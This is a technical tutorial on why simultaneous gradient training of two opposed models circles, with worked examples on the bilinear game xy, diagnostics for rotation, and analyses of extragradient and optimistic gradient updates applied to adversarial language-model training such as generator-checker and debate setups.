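# Optimistic, extragradient, consensus and symplectic updates for two-player training that circles

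## Why gradient steps circle in a two-player game

Some machine-learning systems train two models against each other. One produces an image, a solution or an argument, the other scores or attacks it, and each model's training signal depends on what the other currently does. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a single model, takes small steps that lower one fixed loss, but two opposed models have no common loss to lower. Small steps that improve each model separately can move the pair around the point where both would settle without ever reaching it. Researchers have proposed four update rules that cancel this circling: extragradient, optimistic gradient, consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment. Much of this work concerned image generators, but the question of how to prevent circling now comes up for language models too.

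*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one such pair. A generator rewrites a correct step from a worked mathematics solution, and a checker, which grades solutions step by step, labels the rewritten step correct or incorrect. The checker scores +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. The generator scores +1 if its step is wrong and the checker accepts it, 0 if its step is wrong and the checker rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. An error that scores well for the generator therefore stops doing so once the checker learns to spot it, and the checker's new skill becomes less useful when the generator moves on to another kind of error. To keep the checker from forgetting old errors, Juneja and colleagues mix the output of past generators into its training data.

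In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes solutions and also plays the critic who argues against them. A frozen judge model votes eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward r is its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) alternated between training a translator, which rewrites solutions into a form that is easier to check, and a verifier, which scores the rewritten solutions.

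A toy version of the generator and checker shows the chase. Suppose the generator plants an arithmetic slip with probability p and a logical gap otherwise. The checker can look for only one kind of error at a time, and looks for arithmetic slips with probability q. It catches the error with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). While q is above one half, the generator gains by planting more logical gaps, so p falls. Once p is below one half, the checker gains by looking for gaps more often, so q falls too. Once q is also below one half, the generator gains by planting more arithmetic slips, so p rises again. The only point where neither gains by moving is p = q = ½. With x = p − ½ and y = q − ½, the probability of a catch becomes ½ + 2xy, so apart from constants, the generator is minimising xy and the checker is maximising it.

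### Players, losses and policy gradients

In game theory, the two models are players. Each has a loss, a number that its training lowers; for a model that trains on rewards, the loss is minus the expected reward. A player's strategy is how it plays, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game is zero-sum if the two losses always add up to zero. Kenton and colleagues' rewards add up to 1 instead, which doesn't change the equilibria. Juneja and colleagues' rewards add up to 0 when the generator fools the checker and to 1 when the checker catches a planted error, so their game is not zero-sum. The last iterate is the pair of parameters at the final training step, which a developer would normally keep.

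Language models also need a policy gradient, because a reward arrives only after the model has sampled a whole text, and the sampling can't be differentiated. If a model writes output o with probability π(o) and earns reward R(o), the gradient of its expected reward equals the average, over its own sampled outputs, of R(o) times the gradient of log π(o). This follows from ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns a derivative of a sum over all possible texts into an average that a few samples can estimate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the gradient of log π(o) is the direction in parameter space that makes the output more likely, and R(o) determines whether to move in that direction and how far. In a game, R also depends on the opponent's parameters, so a policy gradient is the right direction only against the current opponent.

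### The game gradient and its two parts

Let w stand for the parameters of both players together. The game gradient F(w) stacks the gradient of each player's own loss with respect to that player's own parameters. In simultaneous gradient descent both players step at once, with step size η:

w ← w − η F(w)

This is the baseline that the four corrected rules modify. (It needs an adjustment for Kenton and colleagues, who train a single set of weights in both roles, so that the two gradients add instead of stacking.)

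Whether these steps settle depends on how F changes from point to point. The game Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Its diagonal blocks contain the curvature of each player's own loss, and its off-diagonal blocks contain the effect of one player's move on the other's gradient. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits J into a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Every square matrix has exactly one such split. In a two-player zero-sum game, each off-diagonal block is the negative transpose of the other, so they cancel in S. S then contains only each player's own curvature, and A contains the interaction between the players.

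Letcher and colleagues call a game a potential game if A = 0 everywhere. F is then the gradient of a single function, even if that function is not given explicitly, and simultaneous steps are ordinary gradient descent on it. Two models that share one loss play a potential game, so the usual experience with gradient descent applies to them.

At the opposite extreme, S = 0 and the game is called Hamiltonian, a term from the mechanics of systems that conserve energy. The conserved quantity here is ½‖F‖², half the squared length of the game gradient, if we replace the discrete steps with a continuous flow that moves w with velocity −F(w). Along this flow, ½‖F‖² changes at the rate −FᵀJF, which equals −FᵀSF because the antisymmetric part A satisfies vᵀAv = 0 for every vector v. When S = 0, this rate is zero and the length of F never changes. Since F is zero at an interior equilibrium, a flow that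 starts where F is nonzero cannot reach one, and it orbits. Most games mix the two kinds of motion, and the motion that A produces around an equilibrium is called rotation.

### The game xy, step by step

The toy game above, with its constants removed and no limits on x and y, is the smallest Hamiltonian game. One player picks x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it. The equilibrium is the origin. The losses are xy and −xy, so F = (y, −x), and J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). J is antisymmetric, with eigenvalues +i and −i. The real part of an eigenvalue measures the pull towards the equilibrium and the imaginary part measures the turning, so this game has turning but no pull.

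Take η = 0.1 and start at (1, 0). The first simultaneous step leads to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). The point moves around the origin, and it also moves outwards, since

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance to the origin by √1.01, or about 1.005. A full lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37 percent. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of about 145. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proved this growth law and extended it to bilinear games in many dimensions, in which the loss is linear in each player's parameters separately.

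The outward drift comes entirely from the finite size of the steps. In the continuous flow, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0 and the distance from the origin stays constant. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that the flow follows a circle, while a discrete step follows the tangent and so ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the 10,000 steps that cover the same length of flow time still increase the distance by a factor of 1.65. Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games*, state that simultaneous steps diverge on xy at every learning rate.

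Many developers let the players take turns. If x moves first and y then responds to the new x, the drift disappears. Bailey and colleagues found that alternating steps exactly conserve a quantity, which for this game is x² + y² − ηxy. Its level curves are ellipses, nearly circles when η is small. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the distance to the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026 throughout the run. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general result that alternating steps on a bilinear game stay bounded for step sizes up to 2 divided by the largest singular value of the game's matrix, a limit of 2 for xy.

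Juneja and colleagues alternate in blocks, taking five gradient steps on one model while the other stays frozen. This changes little on xy. The gradient with respect to x depends only on y, so five steps against a frozen y equal one step five times as large. Alternation therefore stops the spiral, but the pair still circles.

### Monotone games and damping

Theorems about the corrected updates nearly always assume at least one of three conditions on F, each of which compares F at two arbitrary points w and w′.

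F is monotone if (F(w) − F(w′)) · (w − w′) ≥ 0 for all w and w′. If w′ is an equilibrium, where F is zero, this means that a gradient step never starts out in a direction that leads away from it. In the game xy, the product is always exactly zero, so F is still monotone, but every step starts at a right angle to the line to the equilibrium. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2020) points out that in zero-sum games F is monotone exactly when the game is convex-concave, meaning that the loss is convex in the minimising player's parameters and concave in the maximising player's.

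F is strongly monotone if the same product is at least μ‖w − w′‖² for some fixed μ > 0. The pull towards the equilibrium is then at least μ times the distance from it. An example is xy + ½μx² − ½μy², which slightly penalises each player for large values of its own parameter.

F is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖F(w) − F(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′, which limits how fast the gradient can change. For xy, L = 1.

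The penalised game also shows how damping works. Its J has μ on the diagonal, so S is μ times the identity matrix and the eigenvalues of J become μ ± i. A simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance to the origin by (1 − ημ)² + η², which is below 1 when η < 2μ/(1 + μ²). With μ = 0.1 the limit on η is about 0.198, so 1,000 steps at the old step size of 0.1 now divide the distance by about 145 instead of multiplying it by 145. With μ = 0.01 the limit drops to about 0.02, and the same 1,000 steps multiply the distance by about 54.

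Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) derived this limit for smooth games in general in *The Numerics of GANs*. If all eigenvalues of J at an equilibrium have positive real parts, plain simultaneous steps converge from nearby as long as η stays below 2a/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue a + bi. Some damping is therefore enough in principle, but when rotation is strong and damping is weak, the steps must be tiny. In the example with μ = 0.01, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 13,900 steps even with the best constant step size. Azizian and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for plain descent at any constant step size.

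Kenton and colleagues cut their learning rate by a factor of four for stability when they moved from one player to two, and they give this as one reason debate training took longer to reach its peak accuracy. The step-size limit would be a reason for such a cut if rotation were causing the instability. But a lower rate also reduces the effect of gradient noise, so the cut alone does not show that rotation was the cause.

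Language-model training often adds damping through an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, or a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Juneja and colleagues use both. They argue that these terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, and that F is therefore strongly monotone. That inference holds in a zero-sum game, where the interaction terms cancel out of S. Their game is not zero-sum, so the damping must also be strong enough to outweigh the interaction terms that remain. For example, two players might have the losses ½μx² + cxy and ½μy² + cxy. Each loss is strongly convex in its own player's parameter, but J is symmetric with eigenvalues μ + c and μ − c. If c exceeds μ, gradient steps move the parameters away from the origin along a straight line, without rotation.

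The argument is also about probabilities, whereas training changes network weights. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Gidel and colleagues note that these networks are generally not monotone in their weights. For neural networks, the three conditions apply, at best, near an equilibrium.

### The last iterate and the average

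Older results on learning in games often concern the average of all iterates. An orbit surrounds the equilibrium, so its average can lie almost at the centre even when the last iterate is as far out as the first. Anagnostides and Penna observe that a guarantee for the average can hold whether a run settles or cycles. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not give the average of their strategies, because very different weights can represent the same function. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) gives the example of reordering a network's hidden units, and suggests that weight averaging will work only among networks whose weights are close together.

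Gidel and colleagues showed that with alternating steps on xy, the distance from the average iterate to the origin shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηt) after t steps. With simultaneous steps, the average diverges along with the iterates. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extended the 1/t rate to games over probabilities, for small constant steps and an equilibrium that gives every option some probability. But to use such an average, a developer would have to store and run every past model, which Zhou, Fazel and Du consider prohibitive for language models in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025). They instead want the last iterate to converge, which it does not do on xy with plain gradient steps, whether simultaneous or alternating.

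## Checking whether rotation is what stops a run from converging

A loss that keeps swinging late in training is weak evidence of rotation, because too large a step, sampling noise and a shifting data distribution also produce swings, and cancelling rotation fixes none of these. A steady reward curve can also hide a failure to converge. Suppose the toy generator and checker circle their equilibrium at a distance of 0.3. The probability of a catch swings between 0.41 and 0.59, but a curve smoothed over a lap stays at ½, the equilibrium value. The duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain if each best-responded to the other's current strategy, equals |x| + |y| in this game and never falls below 0.3.

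### Separating the four causes

The simplest test is to restart from a checkpoint several times, changing one thing in each copy.

If the step is too large, halving it ends the swings. Near the minimum of a single loss with curvature a, a step of size η multiplies the parameter's offset from the minimum by 1 − ηa. Once η exceeds 1/a, each step carries the parameter past the minimum, so the gradient flips sign.

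Reducing the step size slows the rotation but does not stop it. For an eigenvalue pair a ± bi of J, a lap takes about 2π/(ηb) steps, so halving η on xy lengthens the lap from 63 steps to 126. The loss completes two cycles per lap because xy has the same value at opposite points of the circle. Each player's behaviour completes one cycle per lap, and the checker's attention to arithmetic slips lags the generator's use of them by a quarter of a lap. Freezing either player stops the rotation. This freezing test is better evidence of rotation than a regular period, because momentum can also make a single model oscillate.

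Swings caused by sampling noise have no fixed period and continue when the opponent is frozen. Quadrupling the batch size halves the standard deviation of the gradient estimate, and the swings should shrink accordingly.

A moving data distribution changes the loss even when both models are frozen, and the change disappears when the loss is measured on a fixed set of prompts. The opponent's outputs are also data, which makes this cause harder to distinguish from rotation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while they are frozen but not while all of them are learning.

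Random noise can also keep a system oscillating when it would otherwise settle. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe these oscillations as quasi-cycles. They trained two small networks on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The pair converged to a fixed point when the share of random moves fell to zero by the end of training, but cycled when a small share remained.

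Rudd-Jones and colleagues also computed summary statistics from the logged parameters. Their estimate of the path's dimension, which is near 0 for a fixed point and near 1 for a closed loop, was 1.15 for matching pennies and 0.44 for the prisoner's dilemma. But nearby paths in matching pennies separated at a slightly positive rate (0.039), which by their scale suggests chaos instead of a cycle. They warn that such estimates depend on how much of the early run one discards and how one projects the parameters, so these statistics are hard to rely on for large models.

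### Playing saved models against each other

A developer can also look for cycles without computing any gradients. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a model that beats its predecessor should also beat all earlier ones. This assumption fails in a cyclic game. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found cycles in repeated rock-paper-scissors when a policy trained only against its latest copy. Training against opponents drawn evenly from the policy's whole history removed the cycle. A measure of the populations' relative performance ended near zero for every method, so it did not show which policies were cycling.

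The test for a generator and a checker is to score every saved generator against every saved checker. If training makes steady progress, later checkers catch more of an old generator's errors. If the pair circles, the catch rate peaks for checkers saved about a quarter of a lap after the generator, returns to average at half a lap, and then drops below average. The largest gain that any saved opponent achieves over the current one is also a lower bound on what a best response would gain. But a cyclic pattern in the scores does not identify the cause, because a model that forgets old skills for some other reason can produce a similar pattern.

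### Eigenvalues near the end of training

The most direct check is to compute the eigenvalues of J at a point where F is close to zero. Rotation is a likely obstacle if their imaginary parts are large and their real parts are small and positive. Two games can have similar step-size limits for different reasons. With a single real eigenvalue of 20, plain descent needs η below 0.1, and at η = 0.05 it reaches the minimum in one step. The penalised game with eigenvalues 0.1 ± i allows steps about twice as large, but even at the best constant η it takes about 139 steps to halve the distance, so only this game has much to gain from a correction for rotation.

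Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, computed the largest-magnitude eigenvalues of J without forming the matrix. They differentiated the dot product F · u for a fixed vector u, which gives Jᵀu with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. Because Jᵀ has the same eigenvalues as J, they could pass this operation to a standard eigenvalue routine. They trained image generators on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and a toy generator on a mixture of two Gaussians, each with two common losses. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts throughout. With the original loss they lay close to the imaginary axis, while a loss with a gradient penalty moved them to the right, which means more damping.

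These results do not show that rotation prevented good performance. Most of the end points were stable, and the generators scored well. Some end points had eigenvalues with negative real parts, so plain gradient flow would leave them, but the generators there scored about as well as those at the stable points.

Berard and colleagues also computed the curvature of each player's own loss and found that the generator was usually at a saddle point. It could have lowered its loss against a frozen discriminator, but the discriminator's response kept the pair in place. A stable point therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium, and if a model drifts away once its opponent is frozen, noise is not necessarily the cause.

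Checking only the largest eigenvalues can also miss slow circling, which may come from small ones. If the run uses Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient, the local motion depends on the rescaled Jacobian, whose eigenvalues can differ considerably from those of J.

### The relative size of S and A

A check that takes less computation measures rotation only along d, the direction in which training is currently moving. Two Hessian-vector products, which multiply a second-derivative matrix by a vector without forming the matrix, give Jd and Jᵀd. Half their sum is Sd, and half their difference is Ad. The length of Ad divided by the length of Sd gives the size of the rotational part relative to the symmetric part along d. For the penalised game with μ = 0.1, this ratio is 10.

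Averaging over random vectors can compare S and A across all directions. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) defines a score equal to ‖A‖²/‖J‖², where the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 for a symmetric matrix to 1 for an antisymmetric one. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per parameter. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) instead estimates ‖J − Jᵀ‖² as the average of ‖νᵀJ − Jν‖² over random normal vectors ν. Since J − Jᵀ = 2A, dividing this average by four gives an estimate of ‖A‖². Both papers measured networks that generate images by removing noise, not games, but the algebra applies to any square Jacobian.

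A large A does not guarantee circling. If J has the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 0), its antisymmetric part is nonzero, but its eigenvalues, about 2.62 and 0.38, are real and positive, so small gradient steps approach the equilibrium without going round it. Because unequal curvature between the players can suppress rotation like this, the eigenvalues still need to be computed when the ratio is high.

### The path-angle plot

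Berard and colleagues designed the path-angle plot to detect rotation with first derivatives alone. Take parameters w₀ from the start of training and w₁ from near the end, and walk along the straight line w(s) = (1 − s)w₀ + s w₁, continuing a little past s = 1. At each point, compute the cosine of the angle between the game gradient and the line:

c(s) = F(w(s)) · (w₁ − w₀) / (‖F(w(s))‖ ‖w₁ − w₀‖)

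With pure attraction, the cosine changes sign near s = 1, because the gradient points along the line on one side of the equilibrium and against it on the other. With pure rotation, the cosine stays near zero except for a bump near s = 1, which appears because w₁ is never exactly at the equilibrium. For example, on xy, if the line is parallel to the x-axis and misses the origin by δ, the cosine at a distance u along the line from the nearest point is δ/√(u² + δ²). This equals 1 at the nearest point and falls to about 0.1 when u = 10δ. When a game has both attraction and rotation, the cosine has both the sign change and the bump.

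Berard and colleagues plotted the norm of the joint gradient beside the cosine to confirm that the end point was nearly stationary. Since noise keeps the parameters moving, they repeated the plot for several well-performing end points and drew the median and quartiles. The cosine showed a bump in every game, and it also changed sign in the games trained on digits and photographs.

They also compared full-batch extragradient with full-batch gradient descent on the mixture of Gaussians. The gradient norm became small with extragradient but kept fluctuating widely with gradient descent. Full batches rule out sampling noise as the cause, but the fluctuation could still come from a step size too large for gradient descent rather than from rotation.

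### Frequencies from the Jacobian and from logged parameters

The speed of rotation is useful for tuning as well as diagnosis. In *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games*, Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2026) use it to tune Lookahead, a method that takes k ordinary steps and then moves only a fraction α of the way from the starting point to the result. They compute the eigenvalues λ of the local Jacobian and write each one-step multiplier 1 − ηλ as a length R and an angle θ. After k steps the length is Rᵏ and the angle is kθ. Lookahead's partial move cancels the rotation best when kθ is close to π, or half a turn, and Rᵏ is close to (1 − α)/α. On xy with step size η = 0.1, this gives k = 32 and α ≈ 0.46, and one Lookahead cycle reduces the distance to the origin to about 3 percent of its previous value.

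Sanyal and colleagues tested the rule on bilinear and quadratic games with 100 dimensions per player and η = 0.01, searching k from 5 to 2,000. It got closer to the equilibrium than extragradient, optimistic gradient and Lookahead with untuned settings. The chosen k fell as the share of rotation grew. They leave image generators and multi-agent reinforcement learning to future work. Their code computes the eigenvalues of a full matrix, which is impossible for a large network, so they suggest estimating them with a few power iterations, which takes less computation.

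Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025), in *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, instead recorded the weights of a digit generator and its discriminator at regular intervals, projected them onto 40 dimensions, and fitted the matrix that best maps each snapshot to the next. An eigenvalue of this matrix with magnitude above 1 suggests divergence, and its angle gives the frequency of oscillation. They also measured how much of the losses' variation was at high frequencies. At a learning rate of 0.15, the largest eigenvalue magnitude was 2.81 for Adam and 1.11 for a memory-saving approximation of symplectic gradient adjustment. At a rate of 0.001, the values were 1.48 and 1.06.

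These figures are poor evidence about rotation. The learning rate of 0.15 is 150 times the one that suited Adam best, so the 2.81 could come from too large a step. At 0.001, the label "unstable" conflicts with Adam's smooth losses, and growth by a factor of 1.48 per snapshot would compound to 10¹⁷ after 100 snapshots. Telling rotation apart from other instability also requires the angles, not just the length. Foglia and colleagues found that image quality barely changed when they switched off the antisymmetric correction, so something else in their optimizer may have produced most of its advantage.

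### Whether the last gradient predicts the next

Optimistic gradient replaces F at step t with 2F(wₜ) − F(wₜ₋₁), so it relies on the previous gradient being informative about the coming one. A developer can check this almost for free. Split each batch into two independent halves and compute two cosines:

- r₀, between the two halves' gradients at the same step;
- r₁, between one half's gradient now and the other half's gradient at the previous step.

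If the noise level and the gradient's length change little between steps, r₁/r₀ estimates the cosine between the true gradients at those steps. On xy with η = 0.1, this cosine is 0.995. The halves must be independent, because shared samples would correlate their noise and make the gradients look more aligned than they are.

A high ratio is not enough, because r₀ may be tiny. If the noise in a half-batch gradient has total variance σ², then r₀ is about ‖F‖²/(‖F‖² + σ²), so r₀ = 0.02 means that σ² is 49 times ‖F‖². The optimistic combination has noise variance 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². The next step subtracts half of the current noise, but only after the new gradient has been evaluated at the displaced point. On xy, the useful signal, which is the change in F over one step, is only a tenth as long as F. At r₀ = 0.02, the noise in the measured difference is about 9,800 times as strong as the signal, in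 squared length. Optimism therefore has little usable signal at that batch size, and noise can even make a corrected update diverge.

Measuring the same cosine over longer gaps helps identify the cause. On xy, it reaches zero after a quarter of a lap and −1 after half a lap. A slow drift keeps it positive, and too large a step size makes it negative after a single step.

### Costs for large models and sampled rewards

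For two models with 7 billion trainable parameters each, one joint gradient in 32-bit numbers occupies 56 gigabytes. An eigenvalue routine that keeps 20 such vectors needs more than a terabyte of memory and dozens of Hessian-vector products. If training changes only small adapter matrices added to frozen models, J covers just those matrices and the calculation becomes practical. A path-angle plot with 20 points and five end points takes 100 joint gradients. The correlation test needs one stored gradient, or a fixed random sample of a million coordinates, which takes 4 megabytes per step. The grid of saved models needs no gradients, but ten checkpoints of each player make 100 pairings to evaluate.

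Policy gradients can make the second-derivative readings misleading. The usual training loss multiplies log π(o) by a reward that the software treats as a constant. Differentiating it again with respect to the opponent's weights gives zero, so A appears to be zero however strongly the players interact. In a zero-sum game, finite differences avoid this problem. The method is to shift one player's weights slightly, sample new outputs, and estimate both players' gradients again. The change in that player's own gradient comes from S, and the change in the opponent's gradient comes from A. Foglia and colleagues recommend computing the gradients before and after the shift on the same mini-batch. With language models one can reuse the prompts, but the sampled texts still differ, and dividing by a small shift magnifies that noise.

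The path-angle plot can still be used with policy gradients after one correction. Noise makes the estimated gradient too long, which flattens the bump. Taking the dot product of two independent gradient estimates corrects this by estimating ‖F‖² without that bias. The restarted copies, the grid and the correlation test are the natural place to start because they need no second derivatives.

| Reading | Likely cause | First change to try |
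|---|---|---|
| Gradient flips at nearly every step; half the step size ends it | Step too large | Lower the learning rate |
| No fixed period; swings shrink with a larger batch and persist against a frozen opponent | Sampling noise | Larger batches or a decaying learning rate |
| Loss moves while both models are frozen, but not on fixed prompts | Moving data | Stabilise the data mix |
| Period lengthens at a smaller step; freezing one player ends the circling; imaginary parts exceed real parts | Rotation | More damping or a corrected update |
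| Signs of rotation, r₀ well above zero and r₁ close to it | Rotation with predictable gradients | Optimistic gradient |
| Signs of rotation, but r₀ near zero | Rotation and heavy noise | Larger batches before any correction |
| Complex eigenvalues, but good scores against old and new opponents | Rotation that does little harm | Keep the optimizer |

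## Extragradient and optimistic gradient

Simultaneous gradient steps on xy spiral outwards because each step uses the gradient at its starting point. A step that used the gradient at its endpoint would spiral inwards. Extragradient and optimistic gradient approximate such a step with little computation.

### The proximal point step and its two approximations

A proximal point step from z leads to the point z⁺ that satisfies

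z⁺ = z − ηF(z⁺)

The proximal step is implicit, because z⁺ appears on both sides of its equation and must be solved for. Rearranging the equation gives z = z⁺ + ηF(z⁺), which is a simultaneous step from z⁺ back to z with the sign of η reversed. On xy, a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 + η² whatever the sign of η, so the proximal step divides it by 1 + η² and converges at every positive η. With η = 0.1, 1,000 proximal steps divide the distance by about 145, the same factor by which 1,000 simultaneous steps multiply it.

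For two neural networks, solving the equation would require an inner training loop at every step. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, showed that both methods in effect estimate F(z⁺) without that loop.

Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step and evaluates the gradient there:

z′ = z − ηF(z)

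z⁺ = z − ηF(z′)

The trial point z′ is a guess at where the proximal step would end. Each update needs two joint gradients, one at z to find z′ and one at z′ for the real step, which starts again from z.

Optimistic gradient, which Popov published in 1980, avoids the second gradient by extrapolating. If the gradient changes over the coming step by as much as it changed over the last one, then F(zₜ₊₁) is about F(zₜ) + (F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)). Putting this estimate into the proximal step gives

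zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η(2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁))

Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced a general version in 2013 for online learning, where a player chooses repeatedly and sees each loss only after choosing.

Mokhtari and colleagues proved that for any smooth loss, one step of either rule matches a proximal step up to an error smaller than order η². A plain gradient step has an error of order η², the same order as the outward drift on xy, so the extra accuracy is just enough to reverse the drift.

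Extragradient doubles the gradient computation and keeps a copy of the parameters at z while computing the gradient at z′. Optimistic gradient instead stores the previous gradient, which takes another 56 gigabytes for the pair of 7-billion-parameter models considered earlier. Extragradient also requires both players to take the trial step together, whereas a player can run optimistic gradient alone, using only gradients from points that the pair actually visited.

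### Both rules on xy

Writing the pair (x, y) as the complex number z = x + iy shortens the algebra, because F(z) = (y, −x) becomes −iz. A simultaneous step then multiplies z by 1 + iη.

In extragradient, the trial point is z′ = (1 + iη)z, and the real step gives

z⁺ = z + iηz′ = (1 − η² + iη)z

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1) and the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1), slightly inside the unit circle. After 1,000 steps, the distance is 0.69 percent of its starting value.

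On xy, the extragradient update is the same as a simultaneous step in the penalised game xy + ½μx² − ½μy² with μ = η, so it acts as damping whose strength equals the step size. Unlike a real penalty, which can move a game's equilibrium, extragradient leaves it in place because the correction is zero wherever F is zero.

Optimistic gradient uses two past points, so its behaviour depends on two numbers. Suppose that every step multiplies z by the same complex number r. The update then requires

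r² = (1 + 2iη)r − iη

and the solutions are r = ½(1 + 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)). When η is at most ½, the squared lengths of these two numbers are ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) and ½(1 − √(1 − 4η²)). The part of the motion that belongs to the smaller one dies out quickly, and from then on each step multiplies the squared distance by

½(1 + √(1 − 4η²))

With η = 0.1 this is 0.9899, and 1,000 steps reduce the distance to about 0.6 percent of its starting value. The first step has no earlier gradient to extrapolate from, so it is an ordinary simultaneous step and moves outwards. The path goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), (0.98, 0.2) and (0.95, 0.296), and only the last of these points is closer to the origin than the start.

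### Step-size limits and cost per gradient

The extragradient factor 1 − η² + η⁴ is below 1 exactly when η < 1. For optimistic gradient with η above ½, the square root becomes imaginary and the larger squared length is ¼(1 + (2η + √(4η² − 1))²). This reaches 1 when 2η + √(4η² − 1) = √3, which gives η = 1/√3, or about 0.577. In a bilinear game whose interaction matrix has largest singular value σ, the step-size limits are 1/σ for extragradient and 1/(√3σ) for optimistic gradient.

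At η = 0.1 both rules make nearly the same progress per step, but extragradient uses two gradients per step, so optimistic gradient is about twice as fast per gradient. After 1,000 gradients, or 500 steps, extragradient still has 8.3 percent of the distance left. The gap widens when each rule uses its best step size. Extragradient is fastest at η = 1/√2, where each step multiplies the squared distance by ¾. Optimistic gradient is fastest at η = ½, where the factor is ½ apart from a slowly growing term. Starting from (1, 0), extragradient takes 98 gradients to reduce the distance to a thousandth of its starting value, and optimistic gradient takes 29.

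That advantage does not carry over to bilinear games that mix strong and weak interactions. Suppose a game has two separate copies of xy, one with interaction strength 1 and one with strength 0.1. The strong copy limits the step size, and the weak copy determines how fast the method converges. With the best constant step size for each method, just below its limit, extragradient needs about 141 gradients to halve the squared distance, and optimistic gradient needs about 207. Extragradient needs fewer because its steps are enough longer to make up for computing two gradients per step.

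Where there is no rotation, both rules can diverge at learning rates where plain gradient descent converges. On a single quadratic loss with curvature a, gradient descent converges for η below 2/a, extragradient for η below 1/a, and optimistic gradient for η below 2/(3a). A developer who switches from gradient descent to optimistic gradient without lowering the learning rate can therefore make a stable run diverge, even if the switch reduces rotation in other parameters.

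The weight on the gradient difference need not equal the step size. Mokhtari and colleagues studied the update

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − αF(zₜ) − β(F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁))

and proved convergence on bilinear games when β is equal to α or slightly below it. On xy with small steps, the squared distance changes by a factor of about 1 + α² − 2αβ. The step contributes the outward drift α², the correction contributes the inward pull 2αβ, and the pair approaches the equilibrium once β exceeds about half of α.

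### Linear rates with damping or pure interaction

A method converges linearly if each step multiplies the error by some fixed factor below 1, so that the error traces a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extragradient and optimistic gradient both converge linearly in two important classes of games.

Mokhtari and colleagues proved that if F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L, setting η = 1/(4L) shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1 − cμ/L per step. The constant c does not depend on the game. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to κ = L/μ, while for plain simultaneous descent it can grow in proportion to κ².

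In the penalised game with μ = 0.01, extragradient with η = 0.7 halves the distance to the equilibrium in five steps (ten gradient evaluations), while plain descent takes about 13,900 steps.

The other class is the bilinear games xᵀBy with a square matrix B of full rank, which have no damping. Mokhtari and colleagues also proved a linear rate for these games, with the number of steps again proportional to κ, which here is the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of B. If the strongest interaction is ten times the weakest, κ is 100. The proven step size for extragradient is about 0.35 divided by the largest singular value. For optimistic gradient it is only 0.025 divided by that value, far below the limit of 0.577 derived above, because the proof treats the rule as a proximal step plus an error and has to keep that error small.

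Daskalakis and colleagues had earlier shown only that optimistic gradient reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in bilinear games. Azizian and colleagues later covered both classes with one condition. They proved linear rates for convex-concave games in which the singular values of J stay above a fixed positive number everywhere, which either damping or interaction can ensure.

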